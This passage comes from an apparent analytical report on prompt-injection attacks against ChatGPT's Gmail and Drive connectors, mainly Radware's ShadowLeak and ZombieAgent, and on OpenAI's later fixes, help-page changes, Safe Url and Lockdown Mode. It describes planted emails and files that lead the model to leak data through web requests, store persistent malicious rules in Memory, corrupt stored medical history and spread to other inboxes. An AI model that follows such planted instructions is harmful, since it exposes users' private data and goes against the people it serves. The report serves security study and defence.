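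The email demonstrations are weaker evidence of how easily an attacker could reach a victim through other connected apps. A search is less likely to retrieve a planted file than a new email, and an outsider usually needs access to the workspace to plant text in a Linear task or a Notion page. Radware also claimed that attackers could steal contracts and meeting notes this way, but its demonstration extracted only a name and an address.

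### A repair without an announcement

On 18 June 2025, two weeks after OpenAI released the Gmail connector for deep research, Radware reported ShadowLeak through Bugcrowd, a platform that handles reports of security flaws for companies. Bugcrowd passed the report to OpenAI the next day, and Radware added a more reliable version of the attack.

According to Radware, OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling the researchers. On 3 September it acknowledged the vulnerability and marked it as resolved. The Record instead wrote that OpenAI had said by early August that the flaw was fixed. Radware's timeline is the better source for what OpenAI told Radware, and its vague date for the fix suggests that the researchers noticed it when they tried the attack again.

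By these dates, OpenAI received Radware's report four weeks before launching ChatGPT agent on 17 July, when it warned that an attacker might obtain data from a connector. A similar theft was already possible in deep research, but OpenAI is not known to have issued such a warning for that feature. It is unclear whether the people who wrote the warning knew about the report, since companies often restrict knowledge of a flaw until they fix it.

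OpenAI had apparently just closed this route when it announced Gmail in ordinary chat on 12 August. The fix may have made the company more confident in the release. But OpenAI had also received a specific report of an email stealing data from a connected mailbox almost eight weeks before it let ChatGPT open mailboxes automatically.

### ZombieAgent and the limits of the August fix

Babo reported a new attack on 26 September, eight days after Radware published ShadowLeak and one day after OpenAI declared connectors generally available. He described it in *ZombieAgent*, which Radware published on 8 January 2026.

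According to Babo, OpenAI had responded to the earlier attacks by forbidding ChatGPT to alter web addresses. ChatGPT could open an address exactly as it received it but could not add anything to it, even if told to. OpenAI had made a similar claim about deep research in February. Babo then found a way to send data out without having ChatGPT change any address, so the rule did not prevent the attack.

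Johann Rehberger, whose earlier work on images Zenity had credited, had already described a similar approach in 2023, as he recalled in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Researchers had also predicted the general pattern in *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024). They recommended stopping ChatGPT from opening arbitrary addresses and expected a "cat and mouse game" between OpenAI and attackers otherwise.

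ZombieAgent showed that the danger extended beyond deep research to ordinary requests. In the email version, the attacker sends a message and waits until the user asks ChatGPT to do anything that involves Gmail. ChatGPT reads the inbox, finds the attacker's instructions and sends private data out from OpenAI's servers before the user sees an answer. Babo also tried a client-side method, using images that the user's browser loaded, but found it less reliable and easier to block.

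Babo did not name the subscription plan or test whether automatic use made the attack easier. It probably did, although ChatGPT would still have had to retrieve the attacker's message.

In another version, the user gives ChatGPT a file containing planted instructions, much as in Zenity's demonstration, and ChatGPT leaks data in the same way. Radware calls this a one-click attack, which is more accurate than Zenity's label.

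### Instructions that stay in memory

The most serious addition used Memory, which Radware notes is on by default. A file that the user shared once could lead ChatGPT to store two rules there. Under the first, ChatGPT would read a particular email from the attacker and follow its instructions whenever the user wrote a message. Under the second, it would save any sensitive information the user mentioned. The attacker could change the instructions by sending a new email. Because the rules were in Memory, they still applied when the user started a new chat.

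Radware also showed that planted instructions could cause harm other than theft. They could alter the medical history ChatGPT had stored about a user, which led to harmful medical advice. In August, Zenity's videos had shown false memories influencing ChatGPT's recommendations, but Radware connected the altered memory to a mailbox.

Babo reported that OpenAI had tried to separate Memory from connectors. A chat that had used connectors could not then use Memory, and ChatGPT would not open an attacker's web address that it found in Memory. The separation was incomplete, and the persistent attack still worked.

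This separation does not fit well with OpenAI's help page of 6 December 2025, where OpenAI told users that ChatGPT might remember relevant information it found through connectors. A strict separation would prevent that. OpenAI may have used "memory" for more than one feature, or the page may have been out of date. Either way, users could not have learned from the page that OpenAI considered the combination risky enough to restrict.

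### How far it could spread

In the last version, the planted email told ChatGPT to collect addresses from the inbox and send them to the attacker's server, which then emailed the same instructions to those addresses. Radware (2026) wrote in its press release that a single malicious email could start a "worm-like campaign" inside an organisation.

A computer worm normally copies itself from one machine to the next, but here the attacker's own server sent the new emails because ChatGPT's Gmail connector could not send any. The attack also worked only if the recipient had connected Gmail to ChatGPT and asked a question that retrieved the message. Many people might meet those conditions in a company that had given everyone ChatGPT, but Radware described no test in which the attack passed through a series of victims.

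The press release was also unclear about how the attack reached ChatGPT's long-term memory. In Babo's report, the persistent attack began with a file that the user shared with ChatGPT, but the press release reads as if one email could both deliver hidden instructions and add rules to memory.

The table compares the two studies.

| | ShadowLeak | ZombieAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Deep research with Gmail and the web | ChatGPT with Gmail, and Memory for the persistent version |
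| What the attacker plants | An email | An email, or a file that the user shares |
| How the data leaves | Request from OpenAI's servers | Request from OpenAI's servers; also images in the browser |
| Connector mainly shown | Gmail | Gmail |
| Connectors inferred | Google Drive, Google Calendar, Outlook and others | Google Drive, Outlook, GitHub and others |
| Success rate claimed | 100%, number of tests not given | 100%, number of tests not given |
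| Reported | 18 June 2025 | 26 September 2025 |
| Fixed | Early August 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| Published | 18 September 2025 | 8 January 2026 |

### Eleven weeks to the second fix

Bugcrowd asked for more details on the day it received the ZombieAgent report. Radware sent an improved version on 29 September. The next day, Bugcrowd confirmed that it had reproduced the attack and forwarded the report to OpenAI. Four weeks later Radware had apparently heard nothing, so it asked Bugcrowd's support staff, and Bugcrowd contacted OpenAI again. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, eleven weeks after Bugcrowd forwarded the report.

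Most of OpenAI's surviving 2025 help pages on connectors date from this period. Ten days before the fix, the general page of 6 December described how ChatGPT used people's Gmail but didn't mention prompt injection. Describing an open flaw in detail would help attackers, but a company can still give general advice about the danger, as OpenAI had done in July for ChatGPT agent.

### Confirmation from outside Radware

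No outside team appears to have published a replication of either attack. Trade press coverage, including Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* and SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT*, relied on Radware's account. Infosecurity Magazine opened its article by saying that the flaws exposed data from Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub, without mentioning that Radware had mostly tested Gmail.

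There is still good evidence that ShadowLeak worked. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to The Record that the company had received the report through its bug bounty programme, said it welcomed such research, and did not dispute the finding. OpenAI later acknowledged, with its figure of 50%, that the attack often succeeded. Rehberger also noticed that OpenAI had strengthened its checks on web addresses around August 2025, which fits Radware's date for the fix.

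The evidence for ZombieAgent is thinner. The closest thing to an independent test is Bugcrowd's reproduction, which is known only from Radware's timeline. The timeline does not show whether Bugcrowd reproduced the persistent and spreading versions or only the basic theft. OpenAI's fix suggests that the company took the report seriously. Three weeks after Radware published the report, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) described a safeguard against leaks through web addresses, but did not mention Radware or say when the safeguard was introduced.

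In *HackedGPT*, the security company Tenable reported seven flaws and attack techniques in ChatGPT, some of which could expose a user's memories and chat history. Tenable found them in GPT-4o and GPT-5, and OpenAI had fixed some by November 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025), researchers built their own agent with access to company documents and a web tool, and a planted web page made it send out a secret through that tool. Both results make Radware's account more plausible, but neither involved a connected mailbox.

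There is no good evidence that criminals used either attack. Radware told The Record that it had not seen anyone exploit ShadowLeak. In the ZombieAgent press release, Radware vice president Pascal Geenens said that attackers were "already exploiting" companies' lack of insight into their AI agents. But the release's legal notice lists that remark as a forward-looking statement, which readers should not take as established fact.

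The claim became stronger as others repeated it. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) says that "incidents of data theft had already occurred" before the December fix. The only thefts Babo's report describes are the researchers' own demonstrations.

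## How were the help pages rewritten afterwards?

OpenAI fixed the ZombieAgent flaw on 16 December 2025 and began calling connectors "apps" on its help pages the next day. It rewrote those pages several times in 2026. By April it mentioned prompt injection on the page for administrators and described a network restriction there that, read literally, would have stopped both of Radware's attacks. By September it had removed the description of that restriction. In November, OpenAI still didn't mention prompt injection in its Q&A on Google data, the page most directly about Gmail, Drive and Calendar.

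### From connectors to apps to plugins

OpenAI seems to have told enterprise customers first that all connectors would become "Apps". It announced the change in an entry for 15 December 2025 in the revision history of its *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), a security guide for large organisations. Its help pages date the change to 17 December. That day OpenAI also invited outside developers to submit their own apps, and *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) gives ordering groceries and searching for a flat as examples. According to Ammon News, connectors in chat became "apps with file search", those in deep research "apps with deep research" and synced connectors "apps with sync".

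OpenAI told administrators that existing connections would keep working, so people who had already connected Gmail had no reason to reconsider. But OpenAI now used the word "app" for both a grocery service, which receives an order, and a mailbox, which strangers can write to.

On 9 July 2026 OpenAI moved the apps into a directory of plugins, according to an English note in *Kontrol Admin, Keamanan, dan Kepatuhan dalam aplikasi (Enterprise, Edu, dan Business)*, the Indonesian version of its administrators' page (copy of 14 July). A plugin can combine connectors with skills, which are written instructions for a task such as summarising notes. Third parties can write skills, so plugins add another source of text for ChatGPT to follow. In the whitepaper, OpenAI advised organisations to evaluate third-party skills before using them.

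OpenAI also withdrew synced connectors in stages. By 28 August 2026, individuals could no longer set one up, according to OpenAI's questions and answers on Google data. Administrators could still set one up for a workspace on 7 September, but by 30 November OpenAI had ended that too. A planted file can therefore no longer be stored in an index, though ChatGPT can still find it by searching Drive directly. The old help page on synced connectors now redirects to the administrators' page.

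### "Locked-down network access"

The earliest copy of the administrators' page with OpenAI's claim that conversations using apps had "locked-down network access" is a third-party mirror from 25 April 2026. OpenAI wrote that this restriction was meant to keep data "between OpenAI and the specific tools you connect". It also wrote that it used testing, monitoring and layered mitigations to reduce the risk of prompt injection.

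OpenAI may have made this claim earlier. In *Strengthening ChatGPT Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a blog post dated 10 December, the consultancy gend.co wrote that OpenAI documented such access for "app conversations". If the date is right, OpenAI was making the claim while ZombieAgent still worked. But the copy of the post is from April 2026, and it uses the word "app" a week before OpenAI adopted it on its help pages, so gend.co may have edited the post later. The post is too weak as evidence to show what administrators could read in 2025.

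Taken literally, the claim is strong. In both ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent, ChatGPT sent private data to the attacker's server during a conversation that used Gmail. Limiting such conversations to OpenAI and the connected services would be what Bargury calls a hard boundary, and it would have blocked those requests however persuasive the planted email was.

However, OpenAI didn't define the term or specify whether the restriction covered web searches, pages that ChatGPT opened or images loaded by the user's browser. It also didn't say whether the restriction began when a user connected Gmail or only once ChatGPT had read something from it. The page was for Business, Enterprise and Edu customers, so Plus and Pro users could not tell whether they had the same protection.

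The literal reading also conflicts with OpenAI's statement that connector data could inform web searches, because a search provider is neither OpenAI nor a tool the user connected. OpenAI probably restricted only some requests, which would fit the qualification it had added to that statement by August.

Even a complete restriction would not have prevented every attack. In Miyamura's demonstration, the attack sent the stolen text out through an email tool that the victim had connected, which is within the boundary OpenAI described. Planted text could also distort an answer or a stored memory without sending anything out.

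### A more cautious version by September

The passage was still there on 22 July 2026, in OpenAI's *Kawalan pentadbir, keselamatan dan pematuhan untuk pemalam dan aplikasi*, a Malay copy that is mostly in English. OpenAI had replaced it by 7 September. The new text lists testing, monitoring, access controls and layered safeguards, followed by the sentence "These measures do not eliminate third-party or prompt-injection risk." It advises administrators to review each connector's permissions, enabled actions, access settings and provider terms. The wording was the same on 30 November.

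OpenAI gave no reason on the page for dropping the network claim. The deletion doesn't prove that OpenAI lifted the restriction, because it also reorganised the whole page and softened other firm statements in the same period. In April it said that it did not train on connector data from organisations, but by September it had added "by default". In April it also said that it logged all calls to connectors, but in September it told customers to confirm which connectors the logs covered before relying on them. OpenAI may have been revising promises that did not hold for every plan and connector, but that is a guess.

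The change to the logs matters if a company has to investigate a leak. According to the whitepaper, OpenAI keeps each log file for 30 days and does not supply records from before a customer began collecting them. Radware published ShadowLeak three months after reporting it. A company that first heard of a similar flaw three months after it was reported would have no logs from the time of the report unless it had been saving them itself.

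The September page describes the remaining risk more openly, but it gives administrators less to check. The July version used the term "locked-down", and a security team could at least have asked OpenAI what that meant.

### Approvals and limits on content

OpenAI gave administrators more control over what ChatGPT could do through a connector. In April, administrators could allow all of a connector's actions, only those that read data, or a selection. They could also decide in advance whether to allow actions that OpenAI added later.

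By 22 July they could also choose when ChatGPT had to ask the user first, from "Always ask" to "Never ask". The middle option, "Important actions", covered actions that might expose sensitive information, be hard to undo or have a meaningful effect outside ChatGPT. By September OpenAI had renamed the options, calling the most permissive "Allow all actions". It warned that this option carried "elevated risk" and left it out of the standard workspace-wide menu, though administrators could still choose it for some individual connectors.

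These settings would have done little against ZombieAgent. Under "Allow read actions", ChatGPT reads Gmail without asking, and the attack stole data through a web request, which is not a connector action. Under "Always ask", ChatGPT would have asked before opening the inbox, but a user who had just requested a summary of their email would naturally have agreed. The settings are more useful against attacks like Miyamura's, in which ChatGPT has to send an email or change a record.

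When OpenAI withdrew sync, administrators also lost the option to exclude particular folders or file types from the Drive index. By 30 November, Enterprise administrators could instead allow or block whole shared drives, but not single folders or files. A company that wanted to keep job applicants' CVs away from ChatGPT would now have to move them to a separate shared drive and block it.

For Outlook, administrators could exclude messages with certain sensitivity labels, the tags that organisations put on confidential mail. This can keep ChatGPT away from the messages an attacker would most want to steal, but it does not filter out a stranger's email, which normally has no such label. OpenAI listed no equivalent for Gmail.

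### The security whitepaper

OpenAI discussed prompt injection at greater length in the June 2026 whitepaper, which is on its public website although every page is marked "Confidential & proprietary". OpenAI said it uses large numbers of artificial attacks to train its models to prioritize instructions from OpenAI and developers over text in documents. It said this had "measurably increased resistance" but gave no measurements.

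It also listed protections that do not depend on the model's judgement alone. Link controls block untrusted destinations, ChatGPT asks for approval before consequential actions, and monitoring systems look for unusual browsing or connector activity. OpenAI then wrote that prompts like those in "the publicized AgentFlayer chain", Zenity's attack on Google Drive, "can be mitigated with monitors and tools". This is a weaker claim than saying that such prompts no longer work. OpenAI did not name ShadowLeak or ZombieAgent, although both had been public for months.

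It is unclear when OpenAI wrote this passage. The first edition must predate the first recorded revision, on 19 November 2025, and none of the three lists of revisions includes a change to the passage. Enterprise customers may therefore have been able to read about an attack on a connector, by name, while the general help page did not mention such attacks. But the lists may leave out smaller rewording, so the June 2026 text isn't enough to date the passage.

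The most useful addition in June 2026 was parameter constraints, which are rules about the values ChatGPT may send to a tool. An administrator can require that an email tool write only to addresses at the company's own domain, or that ChatGPT search only messages from approved senders. The rules apply even if the model tries to follow a planted instruction. Restricting senders is the closest OpenAI came to addressing the problem that anyone can email a mailbox, because ChatGPT would never retrieve a message from an unapproved sender.

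The constraints have limits. OpenAI offered them to Enterprise administrators and marked them as optional in its checklist for introducing connectors. An approved sender can still pass on hostile text, for example by forwarding it or after someone takes over their account. OpenAI also suggested limiting the GitHub connector to an organisation's own projects, but that would not have prevented the GitHub attack of May 2025, in which an outsider posted the planted text on one of the victim's own projects.

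The whitepaper is inconsistent about approvals. In one section, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT requires confirmation before it changes data in an outside service. In a later section, OpenAI wrote that administrators could allow "broader app use" subject to its safety policies. A month later, the administrators' page included "Never ask".

### What users read about their Google data

OpenAI's questions and answers on Google data are for both users and administrators. In the copy of 28 August 2026, OpenAI explained which files ChatGPT can reach, when it trains on Google data, how Memory uses that data and what happens after a user disconnects. OpenAI mainly cautioned that Google data may be sensitive and that people should connect Google only if they are comfortable with ChatGPT using it. This caution is about trust in OpenAI, and a user could be comfortable with ChatGPT reading their email without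 realising that a stranger's email might contain instructions for ChatGPT.

By 23 November OpenAI had added that it does not use data from Google services to target or serve advertisements, with the same exceptions as for training. It had also removed the passages on sync and added the limits on shared drives. OpenAI did not mention prompt injection in either copy. Some of the steps it recommended for privacy, such as disconnecting a Google service or turning off Memory, would also reduce the damage from an attack.

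The table lists the main copies in order of date.

| Page | Copy | Names prompt injection | Controls offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| General page | 6 December 2025 (mirror) | No | Turn off automatic use, disconnect |
| Synced connectors | 7 December 2025 (mirror) | No | Ask ChatGPT not to search internal files |
| Administrators' page | 25 April 2026 (mirror) | Yes, with "locked-down network access" | Roles, choice of actions, limits on synced folders and file types |
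| Security whitepaper | June 2026 | Yes, and names AgentFlayer | Approvals, parameter constraints, limits on which accounts can connect |
| General page | Indexed 6 June 2026, text possibly newer | Not in the passages on tasks and updates | Tasks pause when an action needs approval |
| Administrators' page | 22 July 2026 | Yes, with "locked-down network access" | As in April, plus approval settings |
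| Google data | 28 August 2026 | No | Disconnect, turn off Memory, delete chats, pause tasks |
| Administrators' page | 7 September 2026 | Yes, and says risk remains | Renamed approval settings, limits on workspace-wide sync |
| Google data | 23 November 2026 | No | As in August, plus limits on shared drives for Enterprise |
| Administrators' page | 30 November 2026 | Yes, and says risk remains | Approval settings, limits on shared drives and labelled mail, no sync |

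### Emails that start a task

By August 2026 some users could create a task that ran when a new message arrived in Gmail. OpenAI said that the task could be limited by sender or subject, that it had only the permissions the user had granted, and that pausing or deleting it stopped it from processing new mail.

This removes a step that the 2025 attacks depended on. In Radware's demonstrations, the planted email had no effect until the user asked a question that led ChatGPT to retrieve it. With a Gmail-triggered task, the email's arrival can be enough, and the user may not be at the computer.

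Suppose Priya runs a small shop and sets up a ChatGPT task to record every message with "invoice" in the subject line. A stranger could then make ChatGPT read a message by putting "invoice" in its subject line. Limiting the task to her suppliers' addresses would exclude most strangers, although a criminal who had taken over a supplier's account could still get through.

OpenAI did keep a check on such tasks. It wrote on its general page that a task pauses if an action needs approval and waits for the user to review it. How much this protects Priya depends on her settings. If she has to approve every entry, the task saves her little work, so she has a reason to choose a more permissive option. On the same page, OpenAI described conversations that receive new messages from a Slack channel the user has asked ChatGPT to monitor, which gives anyone who can post there a similar opportunity for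 prompt injection.

### Permission to change files

During the 2025 rollout, OpenAI's own Google connectors could only read. By April 2026, ChatGPT could also edit Google Docs, Sheets and Slides through the Drive connector. These actions were on by default for Business customers and off by default for Enterprise and Edu. The security passage on the same help page still gave "read-only scopes" as its example of the permissions ChatGPT worked within.

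The August Q&A lists actions that create, update, share, move, upload, copy or delete files in Drive. Sharing matters most for data theft, because if a planted instruction led ChatGPT to share a contract with an outsider, the outsider could open it in Google Drive without any request to an unknown website. OpenAI recognised this in the whitepaper, which suggests, among other constraints, limiting sharing to the company's own domain. The university guide of December 2025 had advised switching connectors on because read-only access seemed to carry no significant risk, but that reasoning does not apply to a connector that can share files.

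In organisations, a Google Workspace administrator has to approve the permission for these actions, and a ChatGPT administrator has to leave them enabled. OpenAI explained this mainly as a way to fix errors that appeared when the two settings did not match. Plus and Pro users have no administrator, so they rely on Google's consent screen and ChatGPT's approval prompts. They can also turn on Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI says can block these actions on personal accounts.

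## What new warnings and controls did OpenAI publish afterwards?

While rewriting its help pages, OpenAI also published warnings and added settings that had not existed when the connectors launched. In November 2025 it explained prompt injection to ordinary users. Early in 2026 it described how ChatGPT checks web addresses before opening them and introduced Lockdown Mode, which blocks most of the ways data can leave. Later that year it released agents that keep working in a user's connected accounts while the user is away.

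### An explainer for ordinary users

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, dated 7 November 2025, uses connected email as an example. A user asks an agent to respond to the emails that arrived overnight, and one from an attacker tricks the agent into finding and sharing the user's bank statements. Both the planted text and the private data are in the inbox, whereas OpenAI's July examples for ChatGPT agent had put the planted text on a web page.

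The example involved an agent that could send replies. OpenAI's Gmail connector could only read messages at the time, so people who used it for summaries could easily have thought the warning did not apply to them. But Radware had shown seven weeks earlier that read-only access was enough for a theft.

OpenAI listed some protections already described in its system cards, such as safety training, monitors and confirmation prompts. It added that it automatically generates new attacks to train against, runs programs written by the model in a sandbox (a closed environment that limits the damage they can do), and has ChatGPT ask users to approve some links. It also said it had spent thousands of hours on red teaming for prompt injection alone, and that it pays outside researchers who show a realistic way to expose user data.

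OpenAI can update the monitors quickly when it discovers a new attack. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, had made a similar point about rapid response in October. Willison liked the idea because OpenAI can watch its whole user base for new attack patterns, so each one should work only briefly, but he added that this does not help the first victims. ZombieAgent was still unfixed when OpenAI published the explainer, and it stayed open longer than Willison's reasoning would lead us to expect.

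OpenAI advised users to limit what an agent can access, read confirmation requests carefully, watch the agent on sensitive sites and give it explicit instructions. It warned against broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". That warning is sensible for an agent that can act, but it would have done little against Radware's attacks, which did not need such a broad request.

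Limiting access would have helped more, but OpenAI's example of how to do this was for its web browser, Atlas, where an agent can work while logged out of the user's accounts. OpenAI did not suggest disconnecting Gmail between tasks or turning off automatic use.

OpenAI also wrote that when people connect ChatGPT to other apps, it explains "what risks could arise", such as a site trying to steal their data. This probably refers to the screens users see while connecting an account. A month later, the general help page on connectors contained no such explanation.

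At the end of the explainer, OpenAI claimed that attackers had not yet adopted prompt injection significantly. OpenAI could judge this better than its customers could, because server-side exfiltration happens on its own systems. But it gave no figures, and monitoring can count only the attacks it detects.

OpenAI discussed email again in December, in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). In an example described in eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, the browser's agent found a malicious email while scanning an inbox for a routine task, and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of drafting an out-of-office reply. The attack did damage without stealing any data. OpenAI had trained the new version of the agent against such attacks, but conceded that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

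### Checking web addresses before ChatGPT opens them

In the explainer, OpenAI had promised a report on how it detects that ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to the internet. It published one on 28 January 2026, *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link*, which covers leaks through the web addresses that ChatGPT opens.

OpenAI argued that a list of trusted websites doesn't solve this. Many reputable sites redirect visitors to other addresses, so a link to a trusted site can lead to an attacker's. A strict list would also produce frequent false alarms, and people who see many warnings learn to click through them.

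OpenAI's check therefore tests whether the whole address was already public. A separate program, similar to a search engine's, scans the open web and records the addresses it finds, without access to users' conversations or accounts. Before ChatGPT automatically opens a page or loads an image, the system looks for that exact address in the record. If the address is there, ChatGPT can load it. Otherwise, the system either tells ChatGPT to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

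In the bakery example, the prankster needs ChatGPT to request an address that contains Ana's cake order. That address did not exist until ChatGPT wrote it, so it would not be in the record. The check doesn't depend on the model detecting the attack. It is also stricter than the rule Babo described, which let ChatGPT open any address exactly as it had received it, even one from a stranger's email.

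Ordinary links can trigger the warning too. On a help page about links in ChatGPT's answers (copy of 1 August 2026), OpenAI gives the example of a link to a car search service that includes the user's location, London. The link is useful, but following it tells the service where the user lives. Some websites opt out of being catalogued by OpenAI, and users must confirm every link to them. Users will therefore see the warning in many harmless cases, which is the problem OpenAI wanted to avoid when it rejected lists of trusted sites.

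OpenAI's claim covered only leaks in which the web address itself carries the data. The check does not make a page's content trustworthy or stop the page from giving ChatGPT misleading instructions. Rehberger wrote on Embrace The Red that some OpenAI developers might not know about the safeguard and might therefore leave it out of new features.

### Radware's email as OpenAI's example

On 11 March 2026 OpenAI published *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection*, which used a real attack email as its example. OpenAI credited "external security researchers" without naming them in the text. The email is almost certainly Radware's, because its wording and the user's request match those in the ShadowLeak demonstration.

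OpenAI had found that effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. The example reads like an ordinary office message. Some companies sell an "AI firewall", a filter that sorts incoming text into safe and malicious before the model reads it. OpenAI wrote that such filters usually miss fully developed attacks. To catch them, a filter would have to detect a lie, often without the context.

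OpenAI's alternative was to assume that some attacks will fool the model and to limit the harm they can do. It compared the model to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to that worker, so the company caps refunds and flags suspicious requests.

OpenAI borrowed source-sink analysis from software security to decide where such limits belong. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as an email. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as opening a link or sending data to a third party. An attacker needs both. This analysis overlaps with Willison's three conditions but does not require private data, so it also covers an attack that makes an agent send a false resignation.

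The main limit on the sink side is Safe Url, OpenAI's check on web addresses. If the system asks the user to confirm a request, it shows the information that would be sent. OpenAI said Safe Url also covered pages that Atlas opens or bookmarks, and deep research's pages and searches. Covering those searches matters because OpenAI had told users in December that connector data could inform them. OpenAI did not mention searches in ordinary chat.

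OpenAI said most of the attacks it knew of failed because the model refused, and that Safe Url was for the "rare cases" in which the model was convinced. OpenAI's own example attack succeeded half the time, though OpenAI presumably chose it because it was effective. Safe Url targets the step that ShadowLeak relied on, but OpenAI did not say whether Safe Url was in place when it measured the 50% success rate, and it published no figures on how often Safe Url catches a leak.

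### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode removes whole features, rather than examining each request as Safe Url does. According to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI released it on 13 February to customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu, ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Teachers. On 4 June, a year after Plus and Pro users got the Gmail connector in deep research, OpenAI began extending Lockdown Mode to personal accounts and to Business accounts that customers had set up themselves. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection* confirms that the rollout included free accounts.

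The setting is off by default, and OpenAI has never recommended it for everyone. In February, OpenAI said it was for a small group of users, such as executives or security teams at prominent organisations, and that most people did not need it. By June, OpenAI was also suggesting it for times when a user would give up some features for stricter protection. Stuckey, whom Willison quotes, recommended it to people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or the data they handle.

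With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so "no live network requests leave OpenAI's controlled network" when it browses. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* (copy of 31 October 2026) lists the other restrictions. Deep research and agent mode stop working. ChatGPT can't download files to analyse, and users can't give code in canvas network access. Images may not appear in answers, although users can still upload and generate them. OpenAI and Engadget both contradict Mint's *Why OpenAI is disabling ChatGPT web access to fight prompt injection attacks*, which said in June that image generation was unavailable too.

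These restrictions are deterministic, so they apply whether or not the model recognises an attack. The table compares them with the attacks demonstrated in 2025. Its last column is inferred from OpenAI's description of the mode, because OpenAI has not published a test of the mode against these attacks.

| Demonstration | How the data left | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Zenity's planted document | Image in the answer | Images limited or removed |
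| Miyamura's calendar invitation | Email sent through a custom connector | Blocked on personal accounts; an administrator decides in managed workspaces |
| Radware's ShadowLeak | Request made by deep research | Deep research disabled |
| Radware's ZombieAgent | Request from OpenAI's servers | Only stored copies of pages |

Lockdown Mode affects connectors differently depending on the account. On personal and self-serve Business accounts, it blocks both live access to outside services and actions that change data "when those actions conflict with its security protections". OpenAI doesn't define a conflict. Mint's June summary listed live connectors as blocked, without that condition. Mint also reported that turning on Lockdown Mode switched off developer mode, which Miyamura's attack needed.

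In managed workspaces, an administrator creates a role with Lockdown Mode and assigns people to it. Their connectors keep working unless the administrator disables them, because OpenAI said some critical work depends on them. OpenAI advised against using any connector the organisation does not trust, and against letting a trusted one change data if an attacker might see the result. It placed reading data through trusted connectors in a middle risk group, since this brings in sensitive data but gives an attacker no obvious way to receive it.

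OpenAI also said that the mode "does not prevent prompt injections from appearing in the content ChatGPT processes". An instruction in a stored web page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. Memory keeps working, so planted text could still create false memories, as in Zenity's and Radware's demonstrations. The mode also does not restrict network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant.

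Willison thought Lockdown Mode looked "really good" because it removes the means of sending data out, the easiest of his three conditions to remove, without relying on another AI system that an attacker might also fool. He also concluded that ChatGPT's default settings do not provide robust protection against determined data theft. That inference is reasonable. In April 2026 OpenAI was telling administrators that conversations with connectors already had "locked-down network access". If that had blocked every way of sending data out, Lockdown Mode would have added little for a connected mailbox.

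### The "Elevated Risk" labels

In the same February post, OpenAI announced the "Elevated Risk" labels for people who leave the features on. It wrote that some features that use the network carry risks that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address. ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex would label a short list of these features, with the same guidance in all three products. OpenAI said it would remove a label once its safeguards had improved enough for general use.

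Its one example was from Codex. A developer deciding whether to let the assistant connect to the internet sees the label on the settings screen, with an explanation of what changes, what might go wrong and when the access is appropriate.

The announcement did not name the other features on the list, so it doesn't show whether someone connecting Gmail would see the label. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, in a copy from 5 September 2026, describes extra security considerations for "connected apps and web access" and names prompt injection as the main new risk.

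### One malicious email, with the mode off and on

Suppose Lena, a physiotherapist with a Plus account, has connected Gmail to ChatGPT. A patient has emailed her about a knee injury, and an attacker has sent her an email with hidden instructions to collect patients' names and complaints and pass them on. She asks ChatGPT to summarise the day's mail.

With Lockdown Mode off, ChatGPT retrieves both messages. If the model recognises the attacker's instructions and ignores them, Lena gets an ordinary summary. If it follows them, it tries to open an address containing the patient's name and injury. Safe Url should find that this address was never public, then either block the request or show Lena the information and ask her to confirm. The patient's information doesn't leak if the check works and Lena reads the warning before clicking. The attacker could still spoil the summary, for example by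 making ChatGPT leave out the patient's message.

With the mode on, ChatGPT probably can't open Lena's inbox, because Gmail is a live connection to an outside service. It would read neither the attacker's email nor the patient's, and Lena would have to go through her mail herself. If she pasted the messages into the chat, the hidden instructions might reach the model and distort its answer, but ChatGPT could not open a live page to send anything out.

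She could also turn the mode off for that one chat, which takes two clicks. She may well do so, since she connected Gmail to get the summary, and her protection would then be the same as before.

The result is different if Lena works at a hospital with an Enterprise account, and her administrator has given her a Lockdown Mode role but still allows ChatGPT to read Gmail. She gets her summary, and the attacker's email still reaches the model, which may follow its instructions. But ChatGPT can browse only stored pages, so a request to the attacker's server never leaves OpenAI's network. This protects her data only if the administrator also blocks other ways to send data out. If ChatGPT can share Google Drive files with outsiders, the planted email could instruct it to do that instead.

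### Flaws in the newer protections

Allan (2026) reports in *Sikkerhedshul i ChatGPT* that in September 2026 the security company Check Point drew attention to a flaw, since fixed, that had let attackers reach data in a connected Gmail account. On 5 November, InfoCom reported in *Ευπάθεια στο ChatGPT επέτρεπε παράκαμψη του lockdown mode και πιθανή υποκλοπή δεδομένων* (2026) that Check Point had also found a way around Lockdown Mode, and that OpenAI had fixed the bypass by 18 September. InfoCom added that the research documented no mass theft of real conversations.

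By 31 October OpenAI's help page said that Lockdown Mode does not guarantee that data can't leave, and that risk may remain through connectors, unforeseen combinations of features or "newly discovered techniques". OpenAI had already fixed the Lockdown Mode flaw by then but did not mention it on the page.

### Agents that work while the user is away

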